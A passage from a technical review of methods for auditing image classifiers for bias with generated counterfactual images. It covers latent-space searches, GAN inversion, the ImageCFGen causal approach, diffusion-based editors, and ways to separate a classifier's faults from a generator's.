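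Li and Xu next added all four named attributes to the penalty and searched again. The new directions mostly changed either the lighting or baldness and hair length. In their published examples, the score for "male" differed by 0.10 to 0.16 between the two ends of the row.

Ten people then named the most noticeable change in each row of images, or said they could not tell. For one pair of classifier and generator, 68% of the answers were baldness or hair length. For another, the most common answer was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude, and skin tone was second at 36%.

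### Cats, towers and bedrooms

The third experiment used standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object images, and on Places365, a collection of scenes. Each generator produced images of only one category, such as cats. Li and Xu dropped the penalty, reasoning that a cat generator can't turn a cat into something else. Their reasoning holds only if every image still shows a recognisable cat. If the search finds a direction that blurs or distorts the cats, a falling score is not evidence of bias.

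The participants' most common answers were the shade of the fur for cats, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, the layout of a conference room and the number of beds in a bedroom. With the Hessian penalty, their answers were scattered or they could not tell. The scores in Li and Xu's examples changed by between 0.18 and 0.84 from one end of the row to the other. A room with two beds is as much a bedroom as a room with one, so if the number of beds caused a change of that size, the classifier has a fault that few auditors would have thought to test for.

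### When several things change at once

The optimiser returns 512 numbers, and a person has to name the attribute they represent by looking at a row of generated images. This is easy if only one thing changes across the row, but in one of Li and Xu's examples, the lighting and the beard changed together. Participants who have to pick the most noticeable change may well say "lighting" while the gender classifier responds to the beard, and agreement among them would not reveal the mistake.

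The same direction can also have different effects on different faces. The one Li and Xu call "bald or hair length" made men balder and changed the length of women's hair.

One proposed fix is to add a beard direction to the penalty and search again. This requires labelled examples of beards, which brings back some of the work the method was meant to save. The auditor could instead treat "lighting" and "beard" as two candidates, edit each separately and measure both effects, as in the audits of named attributes.

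Excluding more directions can make the most important biases harder to find, because they may overlap with the target. Suppose the directions for hair length and gender have a cosine of 0.6. A search restricted to directions perpendicular to gender can then reach a cosine of at most 0.8 with hair length. If the cosine between hair length and gender is 0.9, that maximum falls to 0.44, and the images may no longer look like a change of hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues had the same problem when they orthogonalised named directions, but they knew which attribute they were weakening.

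Li and Xu reply that their penalty discourages overlap but does not forbid it. The choice of latent space also affected their results, as the search found baldness and hair length in W but not in Z, where attributes are more entangled.

### Single coordinates instead of a mixed direction

Searching StyleSpace one coordinate at a time, as StylEx does, usually gives a result that is easier to name than a hyperplane in W. A hyperplane can combine hundreds of coordinates, so it can reveal a bias that appears only when several features change together.

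Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, search single coordinates without training a generator for each classifier. Their system, Detect, uses gradients to estimate how strongly each of 9,088 coordinates affects the classifier's logit. This takes about six seconds per image, compared with 140 seconds for changing each coordinate in turn. Detect then moves the most promising coordinates by a fixed amount and keeps those that lower the logit by more than 40%. A vision-language model receives the original image, the edited version and a map of the differences, and judges whether the attribute that the classifier should detect has changed. If it hasn't, Detect counts the effect as spurious.

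Chen and colleagues tested two glasses detectors, both more than 99% accurate. For a ResNet-50 network, 86 of 415 influential edits (21%) were spurious, including changes to the eyebrows and clothing. For SWAG, a transformer with a reputation for robustness, 113 of 168 (67%) were spurious, and these more often involved lighting or the width of the face. The numbers of spurious edits are fairly close. Much of the difference in percentages arises because ResNet-50 responded to many more edits of the glasses themselves, as a glasses detector should.

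Chen and colleagues found 60 coordinates that repeatedly influenced SWAG. Of these, 39 appear as relevant and 56 as spurious, so at least 35 appear as both. Either these coordinates do different things to different faces, or the vision-language model judged similar edits inconsistently. They also count an edit as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes something else, which could hide a spurious effect. For dog breeds, they skipped the judging step because a general-purpose model may lack the expertise to judge them, and they expect the same problem with medical images.

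### Automatic names, and whether to believe them

Several later methods try to do the last step without a person. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) avoids the need for one by having the user supply the list of attributes, so it can't find an attribute the user left out.

In *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) search for biases first and name them afterwards. They optimise several StyleSpace edits at once to reverse the classifier's answer. For each image they update only the edit that works best, so that different edits can specialise in different biases. To keep the target the same, they use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, instead of a perpendicular direction. Adding this CLIP term changed the edit found for a gender classifier from one that altered the perceived gender to one that removed the smile. However, CLIP may share the classifier's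 bias. If it also treated smiling as a sign of gender, the search would avoid changing the smile, and the auditor could miss the bias.

The method names an edit by comparing the change in CLIP's representation of the image with a list of attributes that GPT-4 wrote. Wang and colleagues tested this on classifiers with planted biases. They trained one gender classifier on 10,000 images of smiling men, 10,000 of unsmiling women, and 100 each of unsmiling men and smiling women. The method ranked "smiling" first for that classifier and "lipstick" first for a glasses classifier. For an age classifier with a planted bias towards bangs, it ranked "bangs" second, after "brown hair". Wang and colleagues argue that the brown hair bias was also real, because 85.82% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA have the label "young". That figure supports their argument only if the share is much lower among other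 faces.

These are more convincing tests than the cosines because the method had to produce the right word. Names further down the list are less reliable. For two faces that had mainly gained lipstick, the top five were "lipstick", "lip fillers", "red hair", "yellow teeth" and "surprised". The ranking also can't include a word that GPT-4 left out, though an auditor can still look at the pictures.

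Other searches use diffusion autoencoders, which pair a diffusion model with a compact latent code. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) needs only the classifier's outputs, so it could work on a commercial system. It makes many small changes to the code of a single image and trains a small network to predict how the classifier's score and the image's appearance will change. The network's gradient gives one direction, and its second derivatives give further directions at right angles to one another. Sobieski and Biecek report that these directions flip decisions across a whole dataset. However, their objective does not keep the target attribute fixed, so a direction may show a legitimate reason for the decision rather than a bias. *DifCluE* (2025) groups the codes within each class and derives several directions from the groups. It needs class labels but no attribute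 names.

Another approach is to guess what the bias is first and then test for it. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D’Incà et al., 2025) starts from a written description of the classifier's task and needs no labelled images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) gives a language model tools for generating and editing images. The agent proposes an attribute, tests it and settles on a description. A separate model then writes prompts for new images with and without the attribute, and if the classifier's scores don't differ enough, the agent revises its description. The agent usually stops after two to four rounds.

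On a benchmark of 130 models with planted biases, the agent improved with each round of checking. It also reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues' check would catch many of the wrong names a person might give a latent direction, because a wrong name should fail to predict the scores of new images. But the new images are not matched pairs. Pictures with crosswalks may also show pedestrians more clearly or from a more familiar angle, so an auditor would still have to remove only the crosswalk from a picture and run the detector again.

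## Auditing real photographs: GAN inversion and the ImageCFGen study

Most of the audits described so far began with a random latent code, so the generator produced both the unedited and the edited image. These audits cover only the kinds of people, rooms or leaves that the generator tends to produce, whereas a classifier in use receives real photographs. An auditor may also need to start from particular photographs, such as benchmark portraits that the classifier gets wrong for unknown reasons, or the picture of someone who disputes a decision.

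A latent edit adds a step to an image's latent code, but a photograph doesn't come with a latent code. The auditor therefore needs GAN inversion, which finds a code that produces a copy of the photograph when fed to the generator, though the copy is rarely exact.

### Three ways to find a code

The most direct method is a search. It starts from some code, generates the picture, measures how far it is from the photograph x, and adjusts the code to shrink the difference. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, write the objective for StyleGAN2 as

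$$w_p,\, n = \arg\min_{w,\,n}\; \text{LPIPS}\big(x,\, G(w, n)\big) + \lambda_n \mathcal{L}_n(n)$$

StylEx also uses LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference. The noise n supplies fine random detail, such as the placement of individual hairs. The second term stops the search from storing important parts of the picture in the noise, where an edit to w would not change them. The search takes 450 steps, or about a minute per photograph on one graphics card.

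An encoder is much faster because it estimates the code in a single pass, which takes less than a second. Denton and colleagues trained their encoder on generated faces with known codes. Other encoders are trained on photographs, which have no true code, so the training penalises differences between each photograph and its copy.

An encoder and a search can also be combined. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found that a search through a 15-layer generator soon got stuck on poor solutions, so they used an encoder to get a first guess and then refined it with a search.

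Roich and colleagues go further and change the generator. They find a code w_p by search, hold it fixed, and then adjust the generator's weights θ until it draws the photograph from that code:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \text{LPIPS}\big(x,\, G(w_p;\theta)\big) + \lambda\, \lVert x - G(w_p;\theta)\rVert_2^2$$

Pivotal tuning takes another 350 steps, and the whole process takes less than three minutes. An optional penalty keeps the images generated from other latent codes nearly unchanged.

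An auditor who tunes this way gets a separate generator for every photograph, while the attribute directions still come from the original generator. The two pictures in each pair share a generator, so comparing them is fair. But the same direction may have slightly different effects across generators, so the auditor has to check a sample of the edits.

### Why a closer copy can be harder to edit

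StyleGAN normally feeds the same 512-number code to every layer, and few photographs closely match any image it can generate this way. The usual remedy is to give each layer its own code. At 1024×1024 pixels, this means 18 codes, or 9,216 numbers, in an extended space called W+. This produces closer copies, but the generator was not trained on most of these combinations of codes, and edits that start from them often go wrong.

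In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) call this the distortion–editability trade-off. Distortion is the difference between the photograph and its copy. Their encoder, e4e, outputs one code plus an offset for each layer. To keep the layers' codes close to W, training penalizes large offsets and uses a discriminator to push each code to resemble genuine codes from W.

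An encoder with neither of e4e's restrictions copied faces more closely than e4e did, with an LPIPS distance of 0.17 against 0.23. But when 87 people compared edited faces side by side, they judged the e4e version more realistic 85.67% of the time. For unedited copies the figure was only 56.33%, so most of the unrestricted encoder's disadvantage in realism appeared after editing. The unrestricted encoder scored better on the edited faces by Fréchet Inception Distance, an automatic measure of realism (62.46 against 81.08, where lower is better), so an auditor who relied on that measure would have picked the encoder whose edits people found less realistic.

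In one of their examples, the unrestricted encoder preserved the saddle on a white horse but gave the horse an unrealistic head. The e4e encoder produced a more realistic head but lost the saddle. If the classifier being audited uses saddles to recognise horses, the e4e copy is the worse one to test it on, even though it looks more realistic.

Roich and colleagues compared four methods on 1,000 celebrity portraits. They scored identity with a face recogniser, where 1 is a perfect match, and applied the same pose edit to each code.

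| Method | LPIPS distance | Identity similarity | Head turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in W | 0.40 | 0.80 | 15.0° |
| Search in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 11.2° |
| e4e encoder | 0.40 | 0.75 | 14.6° |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 14.9° |

(The LPIPS values are comparable only within a paper. The e4e encoder gets 0.40 here and 0.23 in its own paper, although both papers report a squared pixel error of 0.05.)

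Pivotal tuning nearly avoids the trade-off, at least for pose, the only edit whose size Roich and colleagues measured. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that simply running the search for longer brings the copy closer to the original but makes it less editable, perhaps because the search overfits a single picture.

The last column is the most important for an audit. The same latent step turned the head about a quarter less in W+ than in W. If a classifier's score changes in proportion to the angle, an effect of −0.08 measured in W would be −0.06 in W+ for the same classifier. Auditors should therefore measure how much the attribute changed in the pictures, not just the length of the step. Otherwise, if one group's photographs have less editable codes, the classifier will seem less sensitive for that group.

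Tov and colleagues also propose a consistency check that needs no human raters. The auditor encodes a photograph, applies an edit, generates the picture, encodes that picture, and reverses the edit. If f is the edit, the error is the average distance between the first code and the last:

$$\text{LEC} = \mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert E(x) - f^{-1}\big(E(G(f(E(x))))\big) \big\rVert_2$$

A small error suggests that the encoder and the edit work well together. But the comparison starts from the first code, so it can't show whether the encoder had already lost a detail such as a saddle.

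Auditing the ArcFace recogniser with e4e is circular in the same way as using Baltsou and colleagues' face set, because e4e's training uses ArcFace to keep faces recognisable.

### Comparing the edit with the copy

Suppose, with invented scores, that a smile classifier gives a photograph 0.80. Its reconstruction scores 0.68, and the reconstruction with longer hair scores 0.60. Subtracting the photograph's score from the last one gives −0.20, but more than half of that drop came before anyone touched the hair:

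$$\underbrace{f(G(w+d)) - f(x)}_{-0.20} = \underbrace{f(G(w+d)) - f(G(w))}_{-0.08} + \underbrace{f(G(w)) - f(x)}_{-0.12}$$

The edit accounts for −0.08 and the inversion for −0.12. Separating the two also matters for flip rates. With a threshold of 0.70, the photograph counts as smiling and the reconstruction doesn't, so the label flips during inversion, before the edit. Thong and colleagues' skin-tone audit used the reconstruction as its baseline for this reason.

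Even with the right baseline, the edit may have a different effect on the original photograph. One reason is that the same shift in log odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting score. The edit in the example lowers the log odds by 0.35, and the same shift from 0.80 would end at about 0.74, a drop of 0.06 instead of 0.08. A bigger problem arises when the copy lacks something the classifier was using. If the inversion replaces a headscarf with hair and the edit then lengthens that hair, the edited picture differs from the photograph in more than hair length.

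Reporting the inversion term separately for each group therefore also helps. An auditor could drop the photographs with a large inversion term, but these may mostly show people whom the generator reproduces poorly. The audit was extended to photographs to include these people, and dropping the photographs would leave little evidence about them.

### What inversion leaves out

Bau and colleagues studied which objects image generators fail to produce. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 336 object classes, and compared 10,000 generated scenes with 10,000 real ones. They then tried to reconstruct photographs containing the objects that were too rare in the generated scenes. To make reconstruction easier, they adjusted the output of the generator's early layers directly, because the full generator can't produce anything that its later layers can't.

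A church generator left out large human figures and fences, and a bedroom generator left out people and several kinds of furniture. The generators drew the scenes without these objects rather than blurring or distorting them, so a reconstruction can look natural and still lack what the auditor wanted to study.

Inversions of face photographs have similar gaps. *Expressive Talking Head Video Encoding in StyleGAN2 Latent-Space* (2022) reports that e4e failed on some people and missed some facial attributes, possibly because these were rare in the generator's training photographs. In Roich and colleagues' examples, only pivotal tuning reproduced face paint and a hand in front of the face. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) describes another method that makes nearly identical copies of photographs of people from under-represented cultures, including facial tattoos, hairstyles and amulets that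 were missing from the training set. These gaps are therefore avoidable, but the auditor still has to check that a recovered detail, such as an amulet, is still there after the edit.

### Whether some groups lose more than others

Tov et al. and Roich et al. report averages over all faces, which don't show whether inversion works worse for some groups. Better evidence comes from related tasks.

Upsampling turns a tiny image into a detailed one. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on faces with race labels. The methods included PULSE, which searches a GAN's latent space, and pSp, the encoder on which e4e is based. None was statistically fair, and most became less fair when their training data had the racial imbalance of common face collections. However, an upsampler has to invent most of the detail. A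 full photograph constrains the result much more, so the bias in ordinary inversion is probably smaller.

Image compression is closer in one respect, because the encoder receives the whole photograph. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) used nine neural compression models to reduce photographs to very small codes and then reconstruct them. As the codes shrank, African faces became lighter, while the skin of other groups changed less. Standard measures of pixel error barely differed between races, so an auditor who compared only each group's average error would have missed the change.

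Qiu and colleagues measured it with classifiers of skin type and other features. Human annotators confirmed that some features really had changed, but part of the gap came from the classifiers, whose error rates on blurred pictures varied with skin colour. Likewise, if a classifier under audit handles blur worse on dark skin, a slightly blurred reconstruction will shift its scores more for that group.

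Problems can also arise after inversion, when the auditor edits the code. *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* (2024) found darker skin tones harder to control than lighter ones, and its model tended to add glasses when it darkened the skin. Together, these findings give good reason to expect unequal inversion errors, but they don't measure the errors of any particular encoder. An auditor can measure those by asking people to rate skin tone, age and accessories in both the photograph and its copy.

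### ImageCFGen and its causal graph

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma designed a system for photographs from the start. They call it ImageCFGen and describe it in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, which first appeared in 2020. It doesn't use attribute directions. Instead, the encoder and the generator both take a list of attribute labels a, such as black hair or bangs, as an extra input. The reconstruction x_r and the counterfactual x_c are

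$$x_r = G\big(E(x,a),\, a\big), \qquad x_c = G\big(E(x,a),\, a_c\big)$$

where a_c is the altered list. The two pictures share the code from the encoder and differ only in their labels. The encoder and the generator train together against a discriminator that examines pictures, codes and labels jointly. The researchers then freeze the generator and train the encoder further to improve the copies. With a StyleGAN-type generator, this reduced the squared pixel error from 0.177 to 0.103. The copies were still imperfect, so Dash and colleagues used them as the baseline instead of the photographs.

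A structural causal model determines the altered labels in three steps:

1. *Abduction:* encode the photograph, and infer the unexplained part of each attribute's value.
2. *Action:* set the chosen attribute to its new value, whatever its usual causes.
3. *Prediction:* recalculate every attribute that depends on it, and generate the picture.

If the graph has an arrow from youth to grey hair, for example, making a face older can also turn its hair grey. The user draws the arrows, and the researchers estimate the strength of each relationship from the data.

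For its main audit, the ImageCFGen study used a graph with no arrows between attributes. In this graph, hair colour, pale skin and bangs affect the picture but not each other, so the third step has nothing to recalculate. Any generator that accepts labels could therefore produce these counterfactuals. The graph describes only how the labels relate, so if people with pale skin tend to wear more makeup in the training photographs, the generator may still add makeup when it draws pale skin.

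### A classifier that rates attractiveness

The audited classifier predicted CelebA's "attractive" label with 82.6% accuracy. Dash and colleagues sampled 10,000 test photographs and applied each edit to those that lacked the attribute it added. Their bias measure is the share of predicted labels that changed to "attractive" minus the share that changed from it. They also mirrored and brightened the photographs for comparison.

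| Change | Labels changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
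| Mirrored picture | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brightened picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Pale skin had by far the clearest effect. Adding it to the black-hair edit raised the bias from 0.018 to 0.158, and the increases were similar for the other hair colours. Brightening the whole picture changed more labels than any edit, but it changed almost as many in one direction as in the other, so overall brightness is unlikely to explain the result.

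The paper also reports a bias related to hair colour, for which this table gives less support. No hair colour on its own reached 0.05, the level that Dash and colleagues treat as significant. The effect of the combined edits did vary with hair colour, so hair may matter more when the skin is pale. (The text of the paper has most of the changes for blond hair and pale skin going towards "not attractive". The table and the positive bias show the opposite.)

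Dash and colleagues give a proof that zero bias on their measure makes a classifier counterfactually fair, but the proof works only if one computes the bias separately for each picture. Counterfactual fairness means that changing the attribute never changes the output for any individual, and a zero average over many people doesn't guarantee that. Brightening had a bias of almost exactly zero and still changed nearly a fifth of the labels.

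In a test of realism, 66 people looked at ten pairs of images, each a reconstruction and its edited version, and tried to pick the edited one. They got 5.15 right on average, close to the 5 expected from guessing. So the edits add no obvious flaws to the reconstructions, but the test doesn't show that the reconstructions resemble the original photographs or that only the chosen attribute changed.

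The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring the two pictures in a pair differently. The bias for brown hair with pale skin fell from 0.154 to 0.012, and accuracy barely changed, at 82.3%. But ImageCFGen produced the pictures for both the retraining and the test, so the classifier may have learned to ignore pale skin only as it appears in this generator's pictures. Finding out would require a test on photographs or on pictures from a different generator.

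### How the graph changes the answer

In an appendix, Dash and colleagues edited age using a graph with arrows between attributes. In this graph, being young affects grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline, and all four affect the picture. Making faces older produced a bias of −0.136, and making them younger produced a bias of 0.087.

Such arrows can change the measured effect of an edit, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ageing the skin lowers a classifier's score by 0.05, that grey hair lowers it by another 0.10, and that the causal model turns the hair grey in 30% of the faces it ages. With the arrow from age to hair, the average effect of ageing is −0.05 − 0.03 = −0.08. Without it, the hair keeps its colour and the effect is −0.05. Both numbers can be correct, because the first includes the greying that comes with age and the second measures the effect of the skin alone. Dash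 and colleagues didn't repeat the age edit with hair, hairline and glasses held fixed, so we don't know how much of the −0.136 comes from each.

An auditor can't determine from the photographs which arrows to draw in the causal graph. A correlation between age and grey hair is consistent with an arrow in either direction, and if the arrow ran from hair to age, editing age would not change the hair. Common sense is enough to choose the direction in that case, but not always. Dash and colleagues declined to edit CelebA's "Male" label because any graph for it would have to model social conventions. They criticise an earlier graph with arrows from gender to smiling and to narrow eyes. Even with the right arrows, two causal models can make the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different predictions about what a particular person would have looked like if an attribute had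 been different.

The ImageCFGen paper acknowledges that the method depends on accurate knowledge of the causal graph and can fail in unknown ways, and it calls the method unsuitable for deployment. The method's advantage is that its assumptions are written down in the graph, so a critic can object to a particular arrow. When an edit follows a latent direction instead, correlations in the training data determine which other attributes change with the edited one.

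### Contrastive scores without separate effects

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use the same causal vocabulary with a different generator and different scores. For a yes-or-no attribute A and a classifier output Y, they define

$$\text{NEC} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 0} = 0 \mid A=1,\, Y=1), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid A=0,\, Y=0)$$

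The subscript gives the value that the edit assigns to A. Necessity (NEC) is the share of positive results that become negative when the auditor removes the attribute. Sufficiency (SUF) is the share of negative results that become positive when the auditor adds it. Suppose removing makeup changes the label of 10 of 40 "attractive" faces with makeup, and adding it changes the label of 20 of 40 "unattractive" faces without it. Necessity is then 0.25 and sufficiency 0.50, so makeup is often enough for the label but seldom required. These scores resemble the two flip rates in the smile audit, but each also restricts the sample by whether the face already has the attribute.

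To make the edits, Alipour and colleagues trained a small network, called a shift predictor, to move a StyleGAN2 code until an attribute classifier's outputs matched the desired values. A penalty kept the new code near the old one. They started from 200 generated faces and did not invert any photographs. Adding makeup or making the face younger most often changed their attractiveness classifier's label from negative to positive, while adding baldness or a moustache most often did the reverse.

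The ImageCFGen study first tested its scores on a logistic regression with known coefficients, which computes attractiveness from the attribute values. The scores broadly matched the coefficients. This is a useful check, but the regression takes no image as input, so it couldn't respond to an edit's side effects outside the listed attributes.

The causal model assumes that the six attributes under study, including makeup, moustache and "maleness", don't affect one another. In the pictures, however, other attributes change along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues partly present this as a sign of realism, but they concede in their conclusion that the method does not effectively separate the attributes' effects. A high score for a moustache may therefore be partly due to the more masculine face that came with it. ImageCFGen doesn't guarantee pictures free of unintended changes either,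 but it holds the other labels fixed unless the causal graph makes them depend on the edited attribute.

### Diffusion models and instruction-following editors

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise, so inverting one usually means finding the noise that would produce the photograph. A common method runs a deterministic version of the process backwards, adding the noise that the model estimates at each step. Running it forwards again returns approximately the same picture, and changing the text prompt during this forward run produces an edit. Each backward step uses an estimate from a neighbouring noise level, so small errors build up.

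With a diffusion autoencoder, such as the one *DifCluE* uses, the auditor can edit the compact code much as in a GAN. Ilanchezian and colleagues used a simpler method on retinal photographs, adding noise and then steering its removal. This method also has a trade-off between fidelity and editing, because more noise allows larger edits but preserves less of the original.

The reconstruction baseline carries over directly to diffusion models. The auditor inverts the photograph, regenerates it with no edit and the same random settings, and compares the edited picture with that copy. Checking groups separately may matter even more than with GANs. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the diffusion-based models showed severe bias in skin type for African faces, while the one GAN-based model did not. They studied compression and tested few models, so their results are a reason for caution but not enough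 to rank the two types of model. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023), which reconstructs faces from the numbers a face recogniser produces instead of from photographs, also reports that its method sometimes loses the identity of people from under-represented groups.

Many current editors skip inversion and generate a new picture from fresh noise, using the photograph and a written instruction as inputs. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested three of them: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They gave each one 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and 20 instructions, such as to depict the person as a chief executive or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin, race or gender. Two vision-language models scored the 5,040 results and detected lighter skin in 72% to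 75% of the edits of Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for White ones.

Human raters scored the change in skin tone as smaller than the vision-language models did. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the three editors' images averaged 3.18 to 3.22 from the raters and 3.46 to 3.64 from the models. The raters' scores still differed significantly by race, so the disparity looks real even if the percentages are too high. The sample was also small, with only 12 source portraits per racial group.

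If an auditor used one of these editors to lengthen hair, the editor might also lighten the skin, and do so more often for Black faces than for White ones. A classifier that responds to skin tone would then appear to respond to hair length, with a larger effect for Black faces. Describing the person's visible features in the instruction can reduce these unintended changes. With FLUX.2-dev, it lowered the score for unintended race change by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 0.06 for White ones.

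These editors provide no reconstruction to subtract. An auditor could ask for an unchanged picture instead, but the editor may return the photograph almost untouched, without the unintended changes that come with a real edit. It is better to compare two real edits of the same photograph, using prompts that are identical except that one asks for long hair and the other for short hair. Any lightening that both edits share largely cancels out, and human raters can check for lightening that they don't share.

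## Telling the classifier's faults from the generator's

If an editor lightens the skin whenever it lengthens the hair, an audit of hair length partly measures skin tone. Nearly every audit described so far has had some generator confound of this kind. Sorting these confounds by source is useful because a check that catches one often misses another.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Most useful check |
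|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled attributes | The edit changes a second attribute that raters have scored | A man with longer hair gains a beard | Human ratings and statistical adjustment |
| Unrecorded changes | The edit changes something nobody scored | A face edited towards "female" gains earrings | Looking at the pictures; a second generator |
| Artefacts | The edit leaves blur, distortion or a pattern too faint to see | A flip that disappears after JPEG compression | Placebo edits; removing fine detail |
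| Groups drawn badly | The edits fail more often, or look worse, for some people | Fewer usable edits of men than of women | Rejection rates by group |
| Shared labels or training data | Generator, classifier and automatic checker learn the same correlation | Makeup goes with broad smiles in CelebA | Human raters; a generator trained on other photographs |

Visible artefacts are the easiest of the generator's faults to count. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* runs an ordinary face detector on the edited pictures and records how often it fails. A rival diffusion method flipped 99.84% of the classifier's predictions, but the detector failed on significantly more of its pictures. A flipped label is poor evidence about how the classifier treats faces if the detector can no longer find a face in the picture.

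### Splitting a measured effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores how likely a face is to be over 40. Lengthening the hair raises the average score by 0.12. Raters who compare the pictures also see 0.3 units more facial hair, and a separate test shows that the classifier's score rises by 0.20 per unit of facial hair. The beard then accounts for 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, half of the measured effect. In general,

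$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{hair}} + \sum_k \beta_k\,\delta_k + u$$

where δ_k is the change that raters see in attribute k, β_k is the classifier's response to one unit of it, and u is the effect of everything nobody recorded. Subtracting the sum leaves Δ_hair + u, and the auditor has no way to divide that any further.

If the score fell by 0.20 per unit of facial hair, the same calculation would give 0.18 for the hair, and the change in facial hair would have offset a third of that effect. The correction is also only as precise as the estimates it uses. If facial hair changes by 0.2 to 0.4 units and the score rises by 0.15 to 0.25 per unit, the side effect is between 0.03 and 0.10, leaving 0.02 to 0.09 for the hair.

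Suppose that the edit also added earrings to 40% of the faces, and that earrings raise the score by 0.10. They contribute 0.04, so the hair's own effect is 0.02, not 0.06. A regression can't correct for this, because it divides the effect among the attributes in its table, which doesn't include earrings. It assigns their 0.04 to hair length, or to whichever recorded attribute tends to appear with earrings. Collecting more pictures makes the wrong estimate look more certain, because it narrows the confidence interval.

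Recording a side effect is sometimes not enough either. If every hair edit added exactly 0.3 units of facial hair, the two would always rise together and the regression could not separate their effects. The auditor needs pictures in which the beard changes and the hair doesn't. Those usually come from a beard edit, which has its own side effects.

### Why perpendicular directions still interfere

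Balakrishnan and colleagues used perpendicular attribute directions to limit unintended changes to other attributes. Moving along these directions holds constant only a linear model's estimates of those attributes. Because the image depends nonlinearly on the latent code, the attributes themselves can still change.

A small invented example shows the gap. A code has two numbers, w₁ and w₂. Hair length is w₁, and apparent masculinity is

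$$m = w_2 + 0.3\,w_1^2$$

If the codes scatter symmetrically around zero, a linear model of m has zero slope in w₁, because positive and negative values of w₁ have the same effect. The model's masculinity direction is therefore (0, 1). This is already perpendicular to the hair direction, (1, 0), so orthogonalizing them changes nothing. But moving w₁ from 0 to 1 raises masculinity by 0.3, moving it from 1 to 2 raises it by 0.9, and moving it from −1 to 0 lowers it by 0.3. Averaged over all the faces, a one-unit hair edit raises masculinity by 0.3, while the linear model predicts no change.

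An auditor can also orthogonalise only against directions that someone has labelled, which left out earrings in the gender study.

### Correlations in the training photographs

Entanglement often begins with the photographs. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, measure how strongly a dataset ties two attributes together, assuming that the attributes share causes but don't cause each other. They compare the distribution of attribute Z_i among pictures where Z_j happens to have some value with its distribution when someone *sets* Z_j to that value. Under their assumption, setting Z_j does nothing to Z_i, so the second distribution is just the overall one. Adding up the comparison in both directions gives

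$$C = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z_i, z_j)}{p(z_i)\,p(z_j)}\right]$$

which is twice the mutual information between the attributes, and zero when they are independent. In an invented set of 100 men, 50 have long hair. If 40 of those and 10 of the others have beards, the correlation is 0.6 and C is 0.39. If the numbers are 45 and 5, the correlation is 0.8 and C is 0.74. (Reddy and colleagues call confounding proportional to correlation, but here C nearly doubles while the correlation rises by a third. The two do rise together in this example.)

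An auditor can compute C from the labels before making any edits, and raters should watch the pairs with high values. The formula doesn't apply to pairs such as age and grey hair, where one attribute causes the other. It also describes only the dataset, and a generator may follow the correlations in its training data closely or loosely.

In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) coloured handwritten digits and trained generators on three versions of the data. In the first, colour was independent of the digit. In the second, each digit had its own narrow range of colours. The third was the same as the second, except that 1% of the digits had random colours. They then edited the digit and measured how much the colour changed, when it should have stayed the same. The table gives the results for one variational autoencoder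 (VAE), in percentage points of the colour scale.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training on resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Colour independent of digit | 1.3 | not needed |
| Colour tied to digit, 1% random | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Colour tied to digit, no exceptions | 10.7 | 6.4 |

The network that read the colours was itself off by about 1.4 points on unedited pictures, so the generator in the first row had practically no side effect. Resampling means drawing the training pictures so that digit and colour become independent, which repeats the rare combinations many times. With 1% of exceptions to draw on, it removed most of the problem. Without them it removed less than half, because some combinations did not exist anywhere in the data. (The 8.5 varied widely between training runs.)

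Faces are much harder to model than digits, but the result suggests a simple precaution. An auditor who wants to edit hair without adding beards could collect images of long-haired, clean-shaven men, even if only a few, and sample them more often when training the generator.

Reddy and colleagues propose a different remedy, CONIC, which adds losses to the image-to-image translator CycleGAN to separate the features an edit should change from those it should keep. They report that it can work at about 95% confounding. CONIC is meant to make extra training images for classifiers, and an auditor would still have to check its edits.

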